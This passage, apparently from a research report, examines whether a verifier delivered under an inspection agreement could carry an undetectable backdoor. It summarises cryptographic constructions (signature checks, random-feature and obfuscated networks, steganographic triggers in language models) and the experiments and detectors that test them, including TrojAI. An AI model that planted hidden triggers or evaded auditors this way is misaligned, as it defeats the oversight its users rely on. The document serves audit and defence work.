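With the signature construction, B can check every stored line using only the verification key, which is somewhere in the model, and the signature's position in the line. Since nobody produces a valid signature by accident, this gives a complete list of the times someone used the exemption. Because the backdoor is non-replicable, B could not have made the signatures without the secret signing key, so A can't claim that B framed it. Ngo and colleagues propose a benign use of the same property, in which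 each distributed copy of a model gets its own secret key so that the owner can trace a leak. A could still say that somebody else put the check into the file before delivery, but it would then have to explain why this person's signatures appear on A's own jobs.

The evidence is weaker if the signing key leaks, because B could then sign lines too. Only lines whose hashes B received before the leak would count as evidence.

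With a replicable backdoor such as the checksum, B has to learn the secret pattern, and anyone who knows it can make marks. Innocent lines almost never satisfy the checksum, so a match is still strong evidence, but again only for lines stored before the secret got out. If the trigger was a date, many innocent jobs will have started on it. A match alone then proves nothing, but it gives B a short list of lines to re-examine.

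The 2022 paper also contains a replicable backdoor that hides in a network's random starting weights. A can flip the verdict on any input by adding the same secret set of small changes. Goldwasser and colleagues note that anyone who has seen a single marked input can do the same to any other input. If the secret leaked, B could prove the backdoor exists by adding the changes to any few lines and watching every verdict flip. But the verdicts would flip on marked and unmarked lines alike, so B could not tell from the flips alone which of the stored lines A had marked.

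If somebody planted the backdoor by poisoning the training data, stored lines could help even without a leak, once an investigation had identified enough of them as triggers. Kaneko names analysis after an incident as one practical source of such examples. With as many labelled examples as the attacker used, B could reconstruct the rule and search the rest of the archive for other marked lines. But the attacker may have used thousands, and A might mark only a few jobs a year, so B may not find enough examples.

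Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a check that needs neither a leak nor known triggers. For each stored line that passed, B repeatedly changes a few digits at random and checks the verdict each time. An ordinary compliant line mostly keeps its verdict. A signed line loses its exemption if even one digit of its signature is wrong, so nearly all its altered copies come back as "violation". However, B must choose in advance how many digits to change, and a builder who expects this check can design a trigger that still works after that many changes.

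## Can an auditor find it by reading the model's weights?

If A hands over the verifier's complete file, B can search the weights for the signature check. A might respond with *program obfuscation*, a family of cryptographic methods that rewrite a program so that it still works but nobody can follow it. Goldwasser and colleagues think this might make a backdoor harder to remove, but say the known guarantees are too weak to ensure that it stays hidden. They also describe a backdoor that adds nothing to the network.

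*White-box undetectability* is defined like black-box undetectability, except that B's test program D also reads every weight and the training data of the verifier it is given, either the honest h or the rigged g. No efficient D may report a backdoor noticeably more often for one than for the other. Because D can still run the verifier on any input, white-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability.

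The definition compares g with the output of a particular honest training procedure, so B has to know that procedure. If A can design the network freely, A can explain away a strange block of weights as a design choice. The results below assume that A and B have agreed on the procedure in advance.

### A network with a random first layer

In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced *random Fourier features*, a cheap way to train a classifier. The trainer fills the network's only hidden layer with random numbers, never changes them, and trains just the final layer. The classifier computes

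h(x) = sign[ w₁·cos(2π(r₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ·cos(2π(rₘ·x + bₘ)) ]

Here x is the list of input numbers. Each r is an equally long list of random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and r·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Each b is a random number between 0 and 1, and the w's are the trained weights. Suppose a positive total means "violation" and a negative one "no violation".

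Suppose a hidden unit has r = (0.5, −1.0, 1.2) and b = 0.13, and a log line has the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Then r·x is 0.45 − 0.8 + 0.84 = 0.49. Adding b gives 0.62, and the unit outputs cos(2π × 0.62) = −0.73. Adding any whole number to 0.62 leaves the output unchanged, so 1.62 and 7.62 also give −0.73. Adding a half, or a whole number plus a half, reverses the sign. If A adds 0.6 to the first value and 1.0 to the third, r·x rises by 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5, and the unit outputs +0.73.

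### Tampering only with the random numbers

A can arrange for this to happen in every unit at once. It first picks a secret list of numbers, k, as the backdoor key. It then draws the r's from a distribution that looks like the ordinary bell curve, except that r·k always lies very close to a whole number plus a half. For every unit,

cos(2π(r·(x + k) + b)) = cos(2π(r·x + b) + 2π(r·k)) ≈ −cos(2π(r·x + b))

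Adding k to any log line therefore reverses the sign of every unit, which reverses the total, and "violation" becomes "no violation". This happens whatever the values of the w's, so A can train the final layer honestly, by any method. The match with a half is only approximate, so the proof assumes the total is never extremely close to zero.

The key can be zero in most positions. In the construction, the number of inputs it changes is the total raised to a small power. If A chose the square root, a line with 10,080 power readings would need changes to about 100 of them. The theorem allows smaller powers, but it gives no minimum for a network of a particular size, and a key with very few nonzero positions is easier to find by search.

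A can run the agreed training program on B's data and still deliver a rigged verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even a mathematical proof that A ran the program correctly would not help if it left out where the random numbers came from. A can also show B the random numbers, and they will pass every feasible test. B could instead help generate them, which is one of the methods for checking training.

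The result also undermines certificates of robustness. Suppose B insisted on a training method that guarantees no small change to a log line can alter the verdict. If that method starts from random features, A could deliver a network in which a small change to nearly any log line alters its verdict, and no efficient program could distinguish that network from one that meets the guarantee.

### Stripes in a cloud of points

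Each r is a point in a space with one dimension per input. Honestly generated random points form a round, smooth cloud. A's points form thin parallel layers at right angles to k, a shape cryptographers call *Gaussian pancakes*. Their positions along k cluster at evenly spaced values, but along almost any other direction they look smoothly spread.

Suppose B knows which 100 readings the key changes. In the 2022 construction such a key has length 20, which puts the layers 0.05 standard deviations apart. If B looks along a direction only three degrees off the right one, each layer blurs by about the gap between layers, and the stripes vanish. A random direction in 100 dimensions comes that close less than once in 10^126 tries.

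B might have a better method than guessing, so the proof connects the search to a problem that cryptographers have studied, *continuous learning with errors*. A solver receives many pairs (y, t), where y is a list of bell-curve numbers and t lies between 0 and 1. Either t is pure chance, or it follows a hidden rule,

t = γ(y·s) + e (mod 1)

where s is a secret direction, γ a known scale and e a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to say which of the two it has received.

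If B had an efficient program that recognises A's rigged networks, someone could use it to solve the puzzle. The solver keeps only the pairs in which t is close to a half. The remaining y's are ordinary bell-curve lists if t was random, but lie in layers if t followed the rule. The solver uses these y's as the r's of a network, trains the final layer on B's data, and runs B's program on the result. If the program classifies the network as backdoored, the pairs followed the rule.

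Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang had shown in 2021 that an efficient solution to this puzzle would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for problems about *lattices*. A lattice is a regularly repeating grid of points, possibly in hundreds of dimensions, and the algorithm would find nearly the shortest steps between its points. Nobody knows how to do this efficiently, even on a quantum computer. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on this difficulty, so B's program would lead to a way to break that encryption with a quantum computer.

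This protects A only against auditors with limited computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a moderate number of points contains enough information to reveal the layers. An auditor who could try every direction would find the layers.

The 2022 paper also describes a version for random networks built from *ReLU* units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The attacker makes the random weights vary slightly more along one secret direction that involves few inputs. Adding the key to an input along that direction raises the network's output. Finding the direction is an instance of *sparse principal component analysis*, which the paper connects to finding a hidden group of mutually linked points in a large random graph.

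### A key that may not be worth much

These backdoors apply to networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed during training. Ordinary training adjusts every weight, so Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept.

The trigger is also reusable, since every marked input is the original plus the same k. But working out k by subtraction requires both the marked and unmarked versions of a line, and a real job's log line has no unmarked version.

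Another objection is that the key may not give its holder any special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with *backdoor strength*, which compares what the key holder can do with the best that any efficient attacker without the key can do. A strength above one means that the key gives an advantage. They report that the 2022 Fourier backdoor has a strength below one, so an attacker who has only the network can efficiently outperform the key holder. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

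The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still holds. But such a verifier would be unsafe even if A had built it honestly, because any inspected party with a copy could look for changes that alter its verdict. The key might still be convenient for A, which has to steer its meter readings while a job is running, because A could plan the same small changes for every job instead of computing new ones for each line.

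### Building one with ordinary software

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* tested whether the construction works in practice. Researchers from Old Dominion University and the Laboratory for Advanced Cybersecurity Research implemented it using only two standard Python libraries. They trained a classifier with 64 inputs and 1,200 hidden units, and the key changed 10 of the 64 inputs. The backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate, and a clean one was 68.4% accurate.

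In the first test, the real key reversed 87% of verdicts, while a random fake key reversed 49%, about what chance would produce. According to the theorem, the real key should reverse nearly 100%. It fell short because the software used the loosest permitted setting for how close r·k must be to a half, and small errors accumulated across 1,200 units. With a stricter setting, the real key reversed 99.8% to 99.9% of verdicts.

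Six statistical comparisons with a clean model followed, three on the random weights and three on the classifier's behaviour. None showed a significant difference. Comparisons over ten combinations of network and key size showed none either.

This is weak evidence that an auditor would fail. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, the authors compared two clean models and again found no difference. That shows that the tests rarely raise false alarms, but to show that they can detect a backdoor, the authors would have had to run them on one that they should catch. The networks had at most 128 inputs, a size the authors chose for convenience, and they do not claim that the lattice problem is hard at that scale. They did not let an auditor adapt its search to what it found. They also did not test whether reusing the same changes leaves a pattern in stored inputs, which they say could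 happen.

The experiment does show that planting this backdoor takes only ordinary programming skills. Whether it stays hidden still depends on the mathematics.

### A secret that honest models also contain

Bogdanov and colleagues remove the limit on the auditor's computing power and allow deep networks, but only under three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the n inputs by a table of bell-curve random numbers with m rows and n columns. It compresses the input, so m is smaller than n, and training never changes the table.
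- The remaining layers, taken together, never stretch or shrink the distance between two of their inputs by more than a limited factor. Mathematicians call this property *bi-Lipschitz*.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as power readings would be.

To plant the backdoor, A picks a secret pattern z, with +1 or −1 for each input. It then draws each row r of the table at random, subject to r·z being almost zero. In practice, it draws an ordinary row and shifts each number by about 1/√n. The first layer then gives nearly the same result for x and x + z, and the remaining layers keep the two results close.

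Honest tables contain such patterns too. For a single row of 20 random numbers, there are about a million ways to put a plus or minus sign in front of each number, and on average about 19 of them bring the total within 0.0001 of zero. In larger tables, as long as A doesn't require a total much closer to zero than chance would provide, honest tables all have roughly the same number of suitable patterns. A's table is almost an ordinary one, except that A knows one of its patterns. An auditor with unlimited computing power could list every suitable pattern in A's table, but the lists for honest tables would be similar.

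Their main theorem, Theorem 7, has two parts. It first bounds the *total variation distance* between honest and rigged models, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two can give to any event. This distance is at most

Õ(√(m/n))

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. No test, however long it runs, can have a larger advantage. A backdoor with this property is *statistically undetectable*.

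The theorem's other part concerns what the key is worth. Backdoor strength here is the smallest difference between outputs that any efficient attacker without z can produce, divided by the largest difference between the outputs for x and x + z. Under standard lattice assumptions, it is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(n·m) · β)

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. With n = 10,080 and m = 100, the first term is about 10^30. Depth uses this up. One common type of unit, the *leaky ReLU*, shrinks negative values to a hundredth, so each layer of them can cost a factor of 100, and 15 layers could cancel the whole term.

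### How much the auditor can still learn

The distance √(m/n) shrinks much more slowly than the negligible ε in the cryptographic definition. Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that tells rigged tables from honest ones almost as well as this distance allows. B squares every number in the first layer and adds up the squares. The total is about m × n for an honest table, with chance variation of about √(2mn), and about m less for a rigged one, because A has fixed one combination of numbers in every row.

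The demonstration network has 784 inputs and 256 rows. The honest total is about 200,700, the shortfall 256 and the chance variation 634. If B called a table rigged whenever its total fell below the point halfway between the honest and rigged totals, B would flag about 58% of rigged tables and 42% of honest ones, which is too weak to prove that A rigged a table. But if A supplied a new verifier every month, each with a fresh rigged table, the combined shortfall would be twice the chance variation after about 25 verifiers. With 10,080 inputs and 100 rows, it would take about 800 verifiers.

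The demonstration used Fashion-MNIST, 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network turned each picture into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar pictures near each other. A simple classifier using these lists was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when the researchers greyed the pictures so that adding a scaled-up z would not push any pixel out of range. In one example, an ankle boot and a visibly altered version of it have embeddings much closer together than those of two different boots. The researchers call this a proof of concept and did not calculate the total variation distance for the network.

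A separate experiment on a single layer with 100 inputs compared z with the best patterns that three search methods could find. The search methods left totals of 0.03 to 0.36, against less than 0.000000001 for z, which suggests a strength of about a billion. Theorem 7 does not cover this result. An honest table of that size would almost never contain such an extreme pattern by chance, so an auditor with unlimited computing power could recognise it. The paper suggests that efficient tests would still fail but leaves the question open.

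### A violation that reads as compliance

With this key, A can make two very different inputs produce almost the same output. Suppose x is the log line of a permitted job and x + z describes a forbidden one. If the verifier passes the first, it will normally pass the second. Bogdanov and colleagues mention such false negatives as one possible use.

A has less control here than with a signature, because the violation must differ from a compliant line by z or a multiple of z, and z has to be random for the proof to work. Adding 100 times z to a week of power readings would raise about half of them by 100 watts and lower the rest by the same amount. The average would typically move by only about one watt, which would hardly turn a small training job into an oversized one. The key would be more useful to A if the rule depended on fine detail in the readings, such as a rhythm that distinguishes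 training from other work.

The theorem's claim about strength also does not cover a verifier that outputs only yes or no, because such a verifier gives the same verdict on countless inputs and anyone can find two that it treats alike. The construction uses embeddings partly because a classifier's final layers would probably break the bi-Lipschitz constraint. With those layers added, the rigged table would be just as hard to detect, and z would still work as long as the layers did not magnify small differences, but the proof that others cannot do the same would no longer hold.

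If z leaked, B could confirm the backdoor with two queries, one with every input set to zero and one with z. Nearly identical outputs would be strong evidence against the builder, since nobody else could feasibly have found z. The paper proposes this as a way for a company to prove that it trained a model.

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues also build collisions from the Fourier construction. If r·k is close to a whole number instead of a whole number plus a half, adding k leaves every unit's output unchanged.

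### Is detection "impossible"?

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk. Their theorems and the later one cover these cases:

| Backdoor | Networks covered | Auditor who cannot find it | What the key does | Can others reuse a leaked trigger? |
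|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Feasible computing power, sees only verdicts | Sets the verdict | No |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer with frozen random weights | Feasible computing power, reads every weight | Reverses the verdict | Yes |
| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer with frozen random weights | Feasible computing power, reads every weight | Raises the output | Yes |
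| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep, with a frozen random first layer and bi-Lipschitz later layers | Unlimited computing power, apart from an advantage of about √(m/n) | Keeps the output nearly the same | Yes |

No efficient method can catch every backdoor. The proof covers every training procedure when auditors see only verdicts, but when they can read the weights, the 2022 proofs cover only two types of small network. Those proofs therefore don't show that inspecting a large, fully trained verifier is pointless. Other researchers have extended the results to pre-trained image classifiers and language models under their own assumptions.

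None of the four gives A a key that reverses verdicts, cannot be copied from a leaked line, and also stays hidden from someone reading the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues list as an open question whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

The theorems also concern only the model, so a white-box undetectable exemption would not protect A if B re-examined the jobs that the verifier had passed.

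B could refuse any verifier with a frozen random layer, which would exclude the three constructions in the table that someone reading the weights can't detect. But B would still have no proof that the verifier it accepted was clean. The warning to assume the risk therefore applies even where detecting a backdoor may not be impossible.

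## Do the proofs cover models large enough to serve as inspectors?

A small network could verify log lines, but a verifier that judges source code or conversations would probably be a large language model, with billions of weights trained together. If B sees only verdicts, the model's size doesn't matter, because the 2022 proof for the signature check covers a language model that outputs "violation" or "no violation".

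The proofs leave a gap for auditors who can read the weights, because the 2022 proofs and the later one by Bogdanov and colleagues all need a frozen random layer. Three other papers aim to cover the networks people use, but each has a different drawback.

### Obfuscating the whole verifier

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers trained networks of any depth. The key holder can set the output to a chosen value while changing each input number by as little as they like. The backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination none of the earlier constructions achieved.

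The proof relies on *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which Boaz Barak and colleagues introduced in 2001. It applies to circuits, which are programs made of logic gates. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, both still work after obfuscation, but no feasible test can reveal which of the two someone started from. For example, "a AND b" and "NOT (NOT a OR NOT b)" always agree. If someone pads the shorter one with idle gates to match the size of the longer one and then obfuscates one of them, a reader cannot work out which it was. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed that such obfuscation is possible under assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded.

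This guarantee does not directly cover A's verifier, because an honest verifier and a rigged one disagree on marked inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues address this with a *pseudorandom generator*, a function that stretches a short random string, the *seed*, into a longer one that no feasible test can tell from a truly random string. If the seed has 128 bits and the output 256, the generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so a truly random 256-bit string has at most a 1 in 2^128 chance of being one of them.

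A verifier can store a string and exempt any input that carries a seed for it. If the string is truly random, almost certainly no such seed exists. The exemption is then unusable, so this verifier agrees with the honest one on every input, and obfuscation makes the two look alike. A instead generates the string from a seed and keeps the seed. To tell A's verifier from the one with the unusable exemption, B would have to tell the generator's output from a random string. If B can neither do that nor distinguish the honest verifier from the one with the unusable exemption, B cannot tell A's verifier from the honest one. The exemption also requires a valid signature on the rest of the input, which makes it non-replicable.

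### The honest verifier must be obfuscated too

The theorem compares A's rigged verifier with an honest one that has been processed the same way. In what Kalavasis and colleagues call the "honest obfuscated pipeline", the builder trains a network, translates it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and translates the result back into a network. They argue that builders have good reasons to obfuscate their networks, since weights can reveal trade secrets and parts of the training data.

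Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models must then contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them contrived. This is a serious weakness for an inspection agreement, because B asked to read the weights to learn how the verifier works, and obfuscation is meant to prevent that. The theorem proves only that B cannot tell a rigged obfuscated verifier from an honest obfuscated one. B should still be able to recognize an obfuscated verifier, since a network that imitates a scrambled circuit should look very different from an ordinarily trained one. B could then refuse it without having to show that it contains a backdoor.

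A could reply that obfuscation stops B from searching the verifier for weaknesses to exploit in B's own jobs. This is a real concern if both countries submit logs to the same model. But B would be giving up nearly all the benefits of white-box access on the word of A, which it distrusts. The agreement could avoid this dispute by fixing the training procedure in advance and forbidding any later rewriting of the verifier.

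The computation required is another obstacle. A network with a billion weights performs at least a billion multiplications per verdict, each multiplication takes many logic gates, and obfuscation enlarges the resulting circuit. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the method as far from practical.

Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the idea to language models. Text has no low-order digits to hide a trigger in, so they assume a *steganographic function*, a way to hide a secret code in the wording of an innocent-looking text and extract it later. The delivered file contains an honest model and a malicious one, and the malicious one takes over when the prompt contains the code. This version leaves out the signature, so anyone who extracts the code from one marked text could hide it in others.

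A language model can also have a backdoor that an auditor may notice but cannot set off. In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built such backdoors by compiling cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), that construction is not fully white-box undetectable. B might notice something odd and reject the model, as with the signature check.

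### Pre-trained image classifiers, with noise added

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not use obfuscation. It changes only the *fully connected* layers at the end of an ordinary pre-trained image classifier, in which every unit takes every output of the previous layer as input. Like the 2022 proof for random ReLU networks, the proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard.

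In those networks, the backdoor was hidden in weights that were random anyway. A backdoor can't be hidden this way in a pre-trained network, because its weights are one particular list of numbers. If B had the original file and subtracted it from A's version, only the planted signal would remain.

The attacker therefore adds bell-curve noise to the weights it alters. Subtracting the original weights leaves B with noise that spreads either equally in all directions or slightly more along a secret one. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem, so knowing the original weights doesn't help B. But the proof now compares the rigged model with a *clean reference model*, which is the pre-trained network plus bell-curve noise that spreads equally in all directions.

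This matters only if the noisy network counts as clean. Choudhary and colleagues define a clean model by its behaviour and show that small noise preserves that behaviour. Suppose a verifier gives a line a score of 4 for "violation" and 1 for "no violation". If the noise moves each score by less than 1.5, "violation" still has the higher score. They assume that the original network has such a margin on nearly all inputs, and they keep the noise too small to overcome it. The noisy network then gives practically the same answers as the original. A detector that judges models by their behaviour must therefore pass the noisy network, and if it is efficient, it must pass the rigged one nearly as often.

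Eggen and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because the reference model is no longer one that training would naturally produce. They also point out that the proof relies on ReLU units, while many modern networks use smoother ones. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate the first objection and answer that only a detector's verdicts matter, not how the reference model was produced.

That answer works for a public model repository, which would not want to reject harmless files. But if the agreed training procedure adds no noise, B can reject every verifier that shows signs of it, rigged or harmless, without rejecting honest builders' work. If B had the original file, B could find the noise by subtracting that file from the verifier. If A trained the verifier itself and kept the original, B would have to recognise the noise among trained weights, and the paper does not test whether anyone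 can.

The guarantee is also weaker than a cryptographic one. The auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem sets no rate. An advantage of 1/log₂(d), where d is the width of the layer, would satisfy the theorem, and at a width of 512 that is 11%. Known algorithms for sparse PCA, though slow, are fast enough to rule out a negligible advantage.

### What the experiments found

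Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 (a widely used image classifier) and a vision transformer. They used three image datasets and ran each of the nine combinations of network and dataset ten times. On CIFAR-10, which contains photographs in ten categories, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, depending on the network. On traffic signs in 43 categories, it worked on 60.8% to 75.0%.

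They then ran three published detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger from the model. Each detector's score was the absolute difference between the share of rigged models it flagged and the share of noisy clean ones, so a perfect detector would score 1. Their average scores were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21. Chance alone could produce such scores, since a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16 with ten rigged and ten clean models. With so few models, the experiment could also have missed a modest ability to detect the backdoor.

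Measuring accuracy on fresh pictures is a much simpler test and seems to work better. On photographs of house numbers, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 85.2% after the attack, while the noisy reference stayed at 94.3%, so this test could have told many of the rigged networks from their references. The theorem rules out telling them apart this way when the layers are sufficiently wide, so either these layers were too narrow or the planted signal was too strong for the theorem to apply. The vision transformer lost only 0.2 to 1.4 points, which B could easily mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

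The proof of undetectability does not depend on the classifier's purpose, but the attack also needs a working trigger. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether one exists for language models, whose inputs are words rather than finely adjustable numbers.

### A conjecture supported by tests

Eggen and colleagues use no noise and have no proof. They reason that any network that separates two classes must have a direction in its inner layers along which the classes differ. They strengthen an existing direction of this kind instead of adding a random one, then compute a change that pushes the input along it.

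They conjecture that no practical test can recognise the result, even if the auditor knows how strong the change is and can estimate its direction. Trained networks store what they have learned in strong directions, so a test that flags strong directions would also flag honest networks. But the conjecture assumes that the auditor cannot train clean models for comparison. That assumption fits a customer who outsources training because it lacks the data or computing power, whereas a state that had agreed the training data with its rival might well be able to train a few hundred small, clean verifiers.

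The experiments covered ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, 16 combinations in all. The trigger moved 85% to 100% of images from the chosen class to the target class. In some cases the backdoor contributed little to this. On one set of tissue images, the same trigger fooled the clean transformer 96% of the time. In one case with blood cells, it almost never fooled the clean transformer but fooled the backdoored one 89% of the time. Overall accuracy fell by up to nine percentage points for ResNet-18 and up to three for the transformer.

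The team then tried several defences. Most of them, such as deleting rarely used weights or cutting off extreme values, aim to destroy a backdoor, so one that survives them might still be noticeable to an auditor. Neural Cleanse, which does look for backdoors, failed in all 16 cases, with success defined as finding the target class in at least half of the runs. These results cover only the tests the team chose, whereas a theorem would also cover tests that nobody has invented yet. Eggen and colleagues say they have no such theorem, but argue that its practical value would be limited because the existing defences already fail.

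### What does an honest transformer look like?

Every proof of undetectability compares a rigged model with an honest one, so it needs an exact description of honest models. Goldwasser and colleagues had one because their honest weights were drawn at random from a known bell curve. Kalavasis and colleagues get one by obfuscating the honest model, and Choudhary and colleagues do so by adding noise to an honest model.

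Nobody has such a description for an ordinarily trained transformer. In principle, a fixed training procedure defines a probability distribution over the trained weights, because the starting weights and the order of examples vary randomly between runs. But training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, and no known formula describes the resulting distribution. Eggen and colleagues think a proof for such networks would probably need such a formula, and describe finding it as an open problem.

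Sampling is the alternative, but the compute it needs depends on the verifier. A small log classifier takes little compute to train repeatedly. Each sample of a large language model requires a complete training run, so B would normally have a single file and nothing to compare it with.

This hampers B as well as the people who write proofs. In a table of independent random numbers, the Marchenko–Pastur law from statistics predicts how strong the strongest direction should be, so a much stronger one would be good evidence of tampering. In a trained network, a direction that strong could just as well come from something the network learned about log lines, and B has no formula for telling the two apart.

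### Does the gap protect real verifiers?

One view is that the limits of the proofs protect B for now. The white-box proofs that cover deep networks all require a frozen random layer, obfuscation or added noise, any of which an agreement could forbid. If A has to deliver a plainly trained transformer, no theorem guarantees that a backdoor in it would be undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues remark that loosely built cryptographic schemes almost always turn out to be insecure, and an improvised backdoor in trained weights may well be insecure too. B can also keep the file, and A cannot know which tests B will have in ten years.

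The other view is that the proofs merely lag behind the attacks. In four years, the proofs' coverage has grown from networks with one hidden layer to pre-trained image classifiers, though with conditions. A needs only a backdoor that B's current tests miss, not a proof, and the experiments with image classifiers suggest that such a backdoor is not hard to make. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that defenders should work on removing backdoors without finding them first.

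B has to accept or refuse the verifier today, so the second view is the safer basis for its decision. The first view matters more to A, which would risk later discovery. That risk may deter a government that expects the agreement to last, but B can't measure how much.

The table below lists the results by what they assume and what the auditor is allowed to see. Except in the last row, each result has a claimed proof.

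| Backdoor | Models covered | Auditor's access | Assumption | Non-replicable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues; Ngo and colleagues built one for image classifiers) | Any classifier | Verdicts only | One-way functions exist | Yes |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer, frozen random weights | Every weight | Lattice problems are hard | No |
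| Random ReLU features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer, frozen random weights | Every weight | Sparse PCA is hard | No |
| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer and bi-Lipschitz later layers | Every weight, unlimited computing power | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for the key's value | No |
| Obfuscated classifier (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Trained networks of any depth, if honest ones are obfuscated too | Every weight | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | Yes |
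| Obfuscated language model (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Language models, if honest ones are obfuscated too | Every weight | As for the obfuscated classifier, plus a steganographic function | No |
| Sparse signal under noise (Choudhary and colleagues) | Pre-trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Every weight | Sparse PCA is hard; a network with added noise counts as clean | No |
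| Strengthened inner direction (Eggen and colleagues) | Tested on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer | Every weight, but no clean models for comparison | Conjecture, supported by tests against chosen defences | No |

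## How well do existing backdoor detectors work?

Researchers have mostly tested backdoor detectors on backdoors they planted themselves, usually by training a model on poisoned examples. These are easier to detect than the provably undetectable constructions, and Country A would have no reason to choose an easy one. B can still learn from the results which backdoors a competent search would catch and what B would need to run such a search.

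### What a detector can examine

The method that takes the least computation examines a model's weights without running the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. The auditor needs a collection of models labeled clean or backdoored. For each model, the auditor computes summary numbers for every layer, such as the largest weight, the average, and the strengths of the strongest directions. An ordinary classifier then learns which combinations of these numbers go with backdoors. Some versions sort the weights first, because the units in a layer have no natural order and two networks that behave identically can list their weights differently.

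Weight analysis works best on small networks with hard tasks. Such a network uses nearly all its weights for the task, so a backdoor has to change some of the weights the task depends on. A huge network with a simple task has many spare weights in which a backdoor can be hidden. Judging a log line is a simple task, so B has good reason to refuse a verifier much larger than the task requires.

*Trigger inversion* searches for an input change that produces a chosen verdict. Neural Cleanse, an early version for image classifiers, searches for the smallest change that would push any picture into a given category, and repeats this for every category. If one category needs a much smaller change than the others, that change is probably a trigger. For A's verifier, B would look for the smallest set of digit changes that turns flagged lines into passed ones. Because there are only two verdicts to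 compare, B would also need some verifiers without backdoors to learn how small a change is suspicious. Such searches usually follow the gradient, which doesn't help when the backdoor checks a signature, because changing one digit of an invalid signature leaves the verdict unchanged.

Text makes the search harder. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. There are therefore more than 10^22 possible five-token triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that inversion methods struggle at this scale.

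Other detectors use a model's *activations*, the numbers that its units pass to one another while it processes an input. A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers often score detectors by *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that scored above 0.99 at recognising when a backdoored language model was about to misbehave, even when their builders had not used the trigger.

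In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied language models with one and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. They split the models' activations into simpler components and found some that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the components that recognised the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so finding them may not be enough to disable the backdoor.

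Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need prompts that trigger the backdoor, which an auditor would not normally have. B could avoid this problem by running a monitor while the verifier is in use, since A's marked lines would then pass through the monitor. If the backdoor is a plain signature check, B would still have to distinguish the unit that responds only to marked lines from all the other units that rarely activate. A would also have to let the monitor run beside its logs.

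The last approach relies on language models memorising parts of their training text, which they can sometimes be made to repeat. If someone planted a backdoor with poisoned examples, the model may repeat those examples too, including the trigger.

### The TrojAI competition

The largest test of detectors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) IARPA announced it in 2019, started it in 2020, and published its final report, by Reese and colleagues, in January 2026.

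The programme ran as a series of competitions. In each round, the US standards institute NIST and its partners trained clean and backdoored models and divided them into three sets. Research teams received the first set, with labels, to develop their detectors. NIST kept the second set on its own servers, where a team could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and see its score. The organisers held back the third set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the second set through repeated submissions.

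A detector had to output the probability that a model contained a backdoor. The first scoring rule penalised confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving detection. The organisers later switched to ROC-AUC. They also released fewer labelled models over time, in some rounds just one clean and one backdoored example, because a real auditor would have few.

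The early rounds used image classifiers. Later ones covered text, agents that move through simulated worlds, malware detectors and, from April 2024, large language models.

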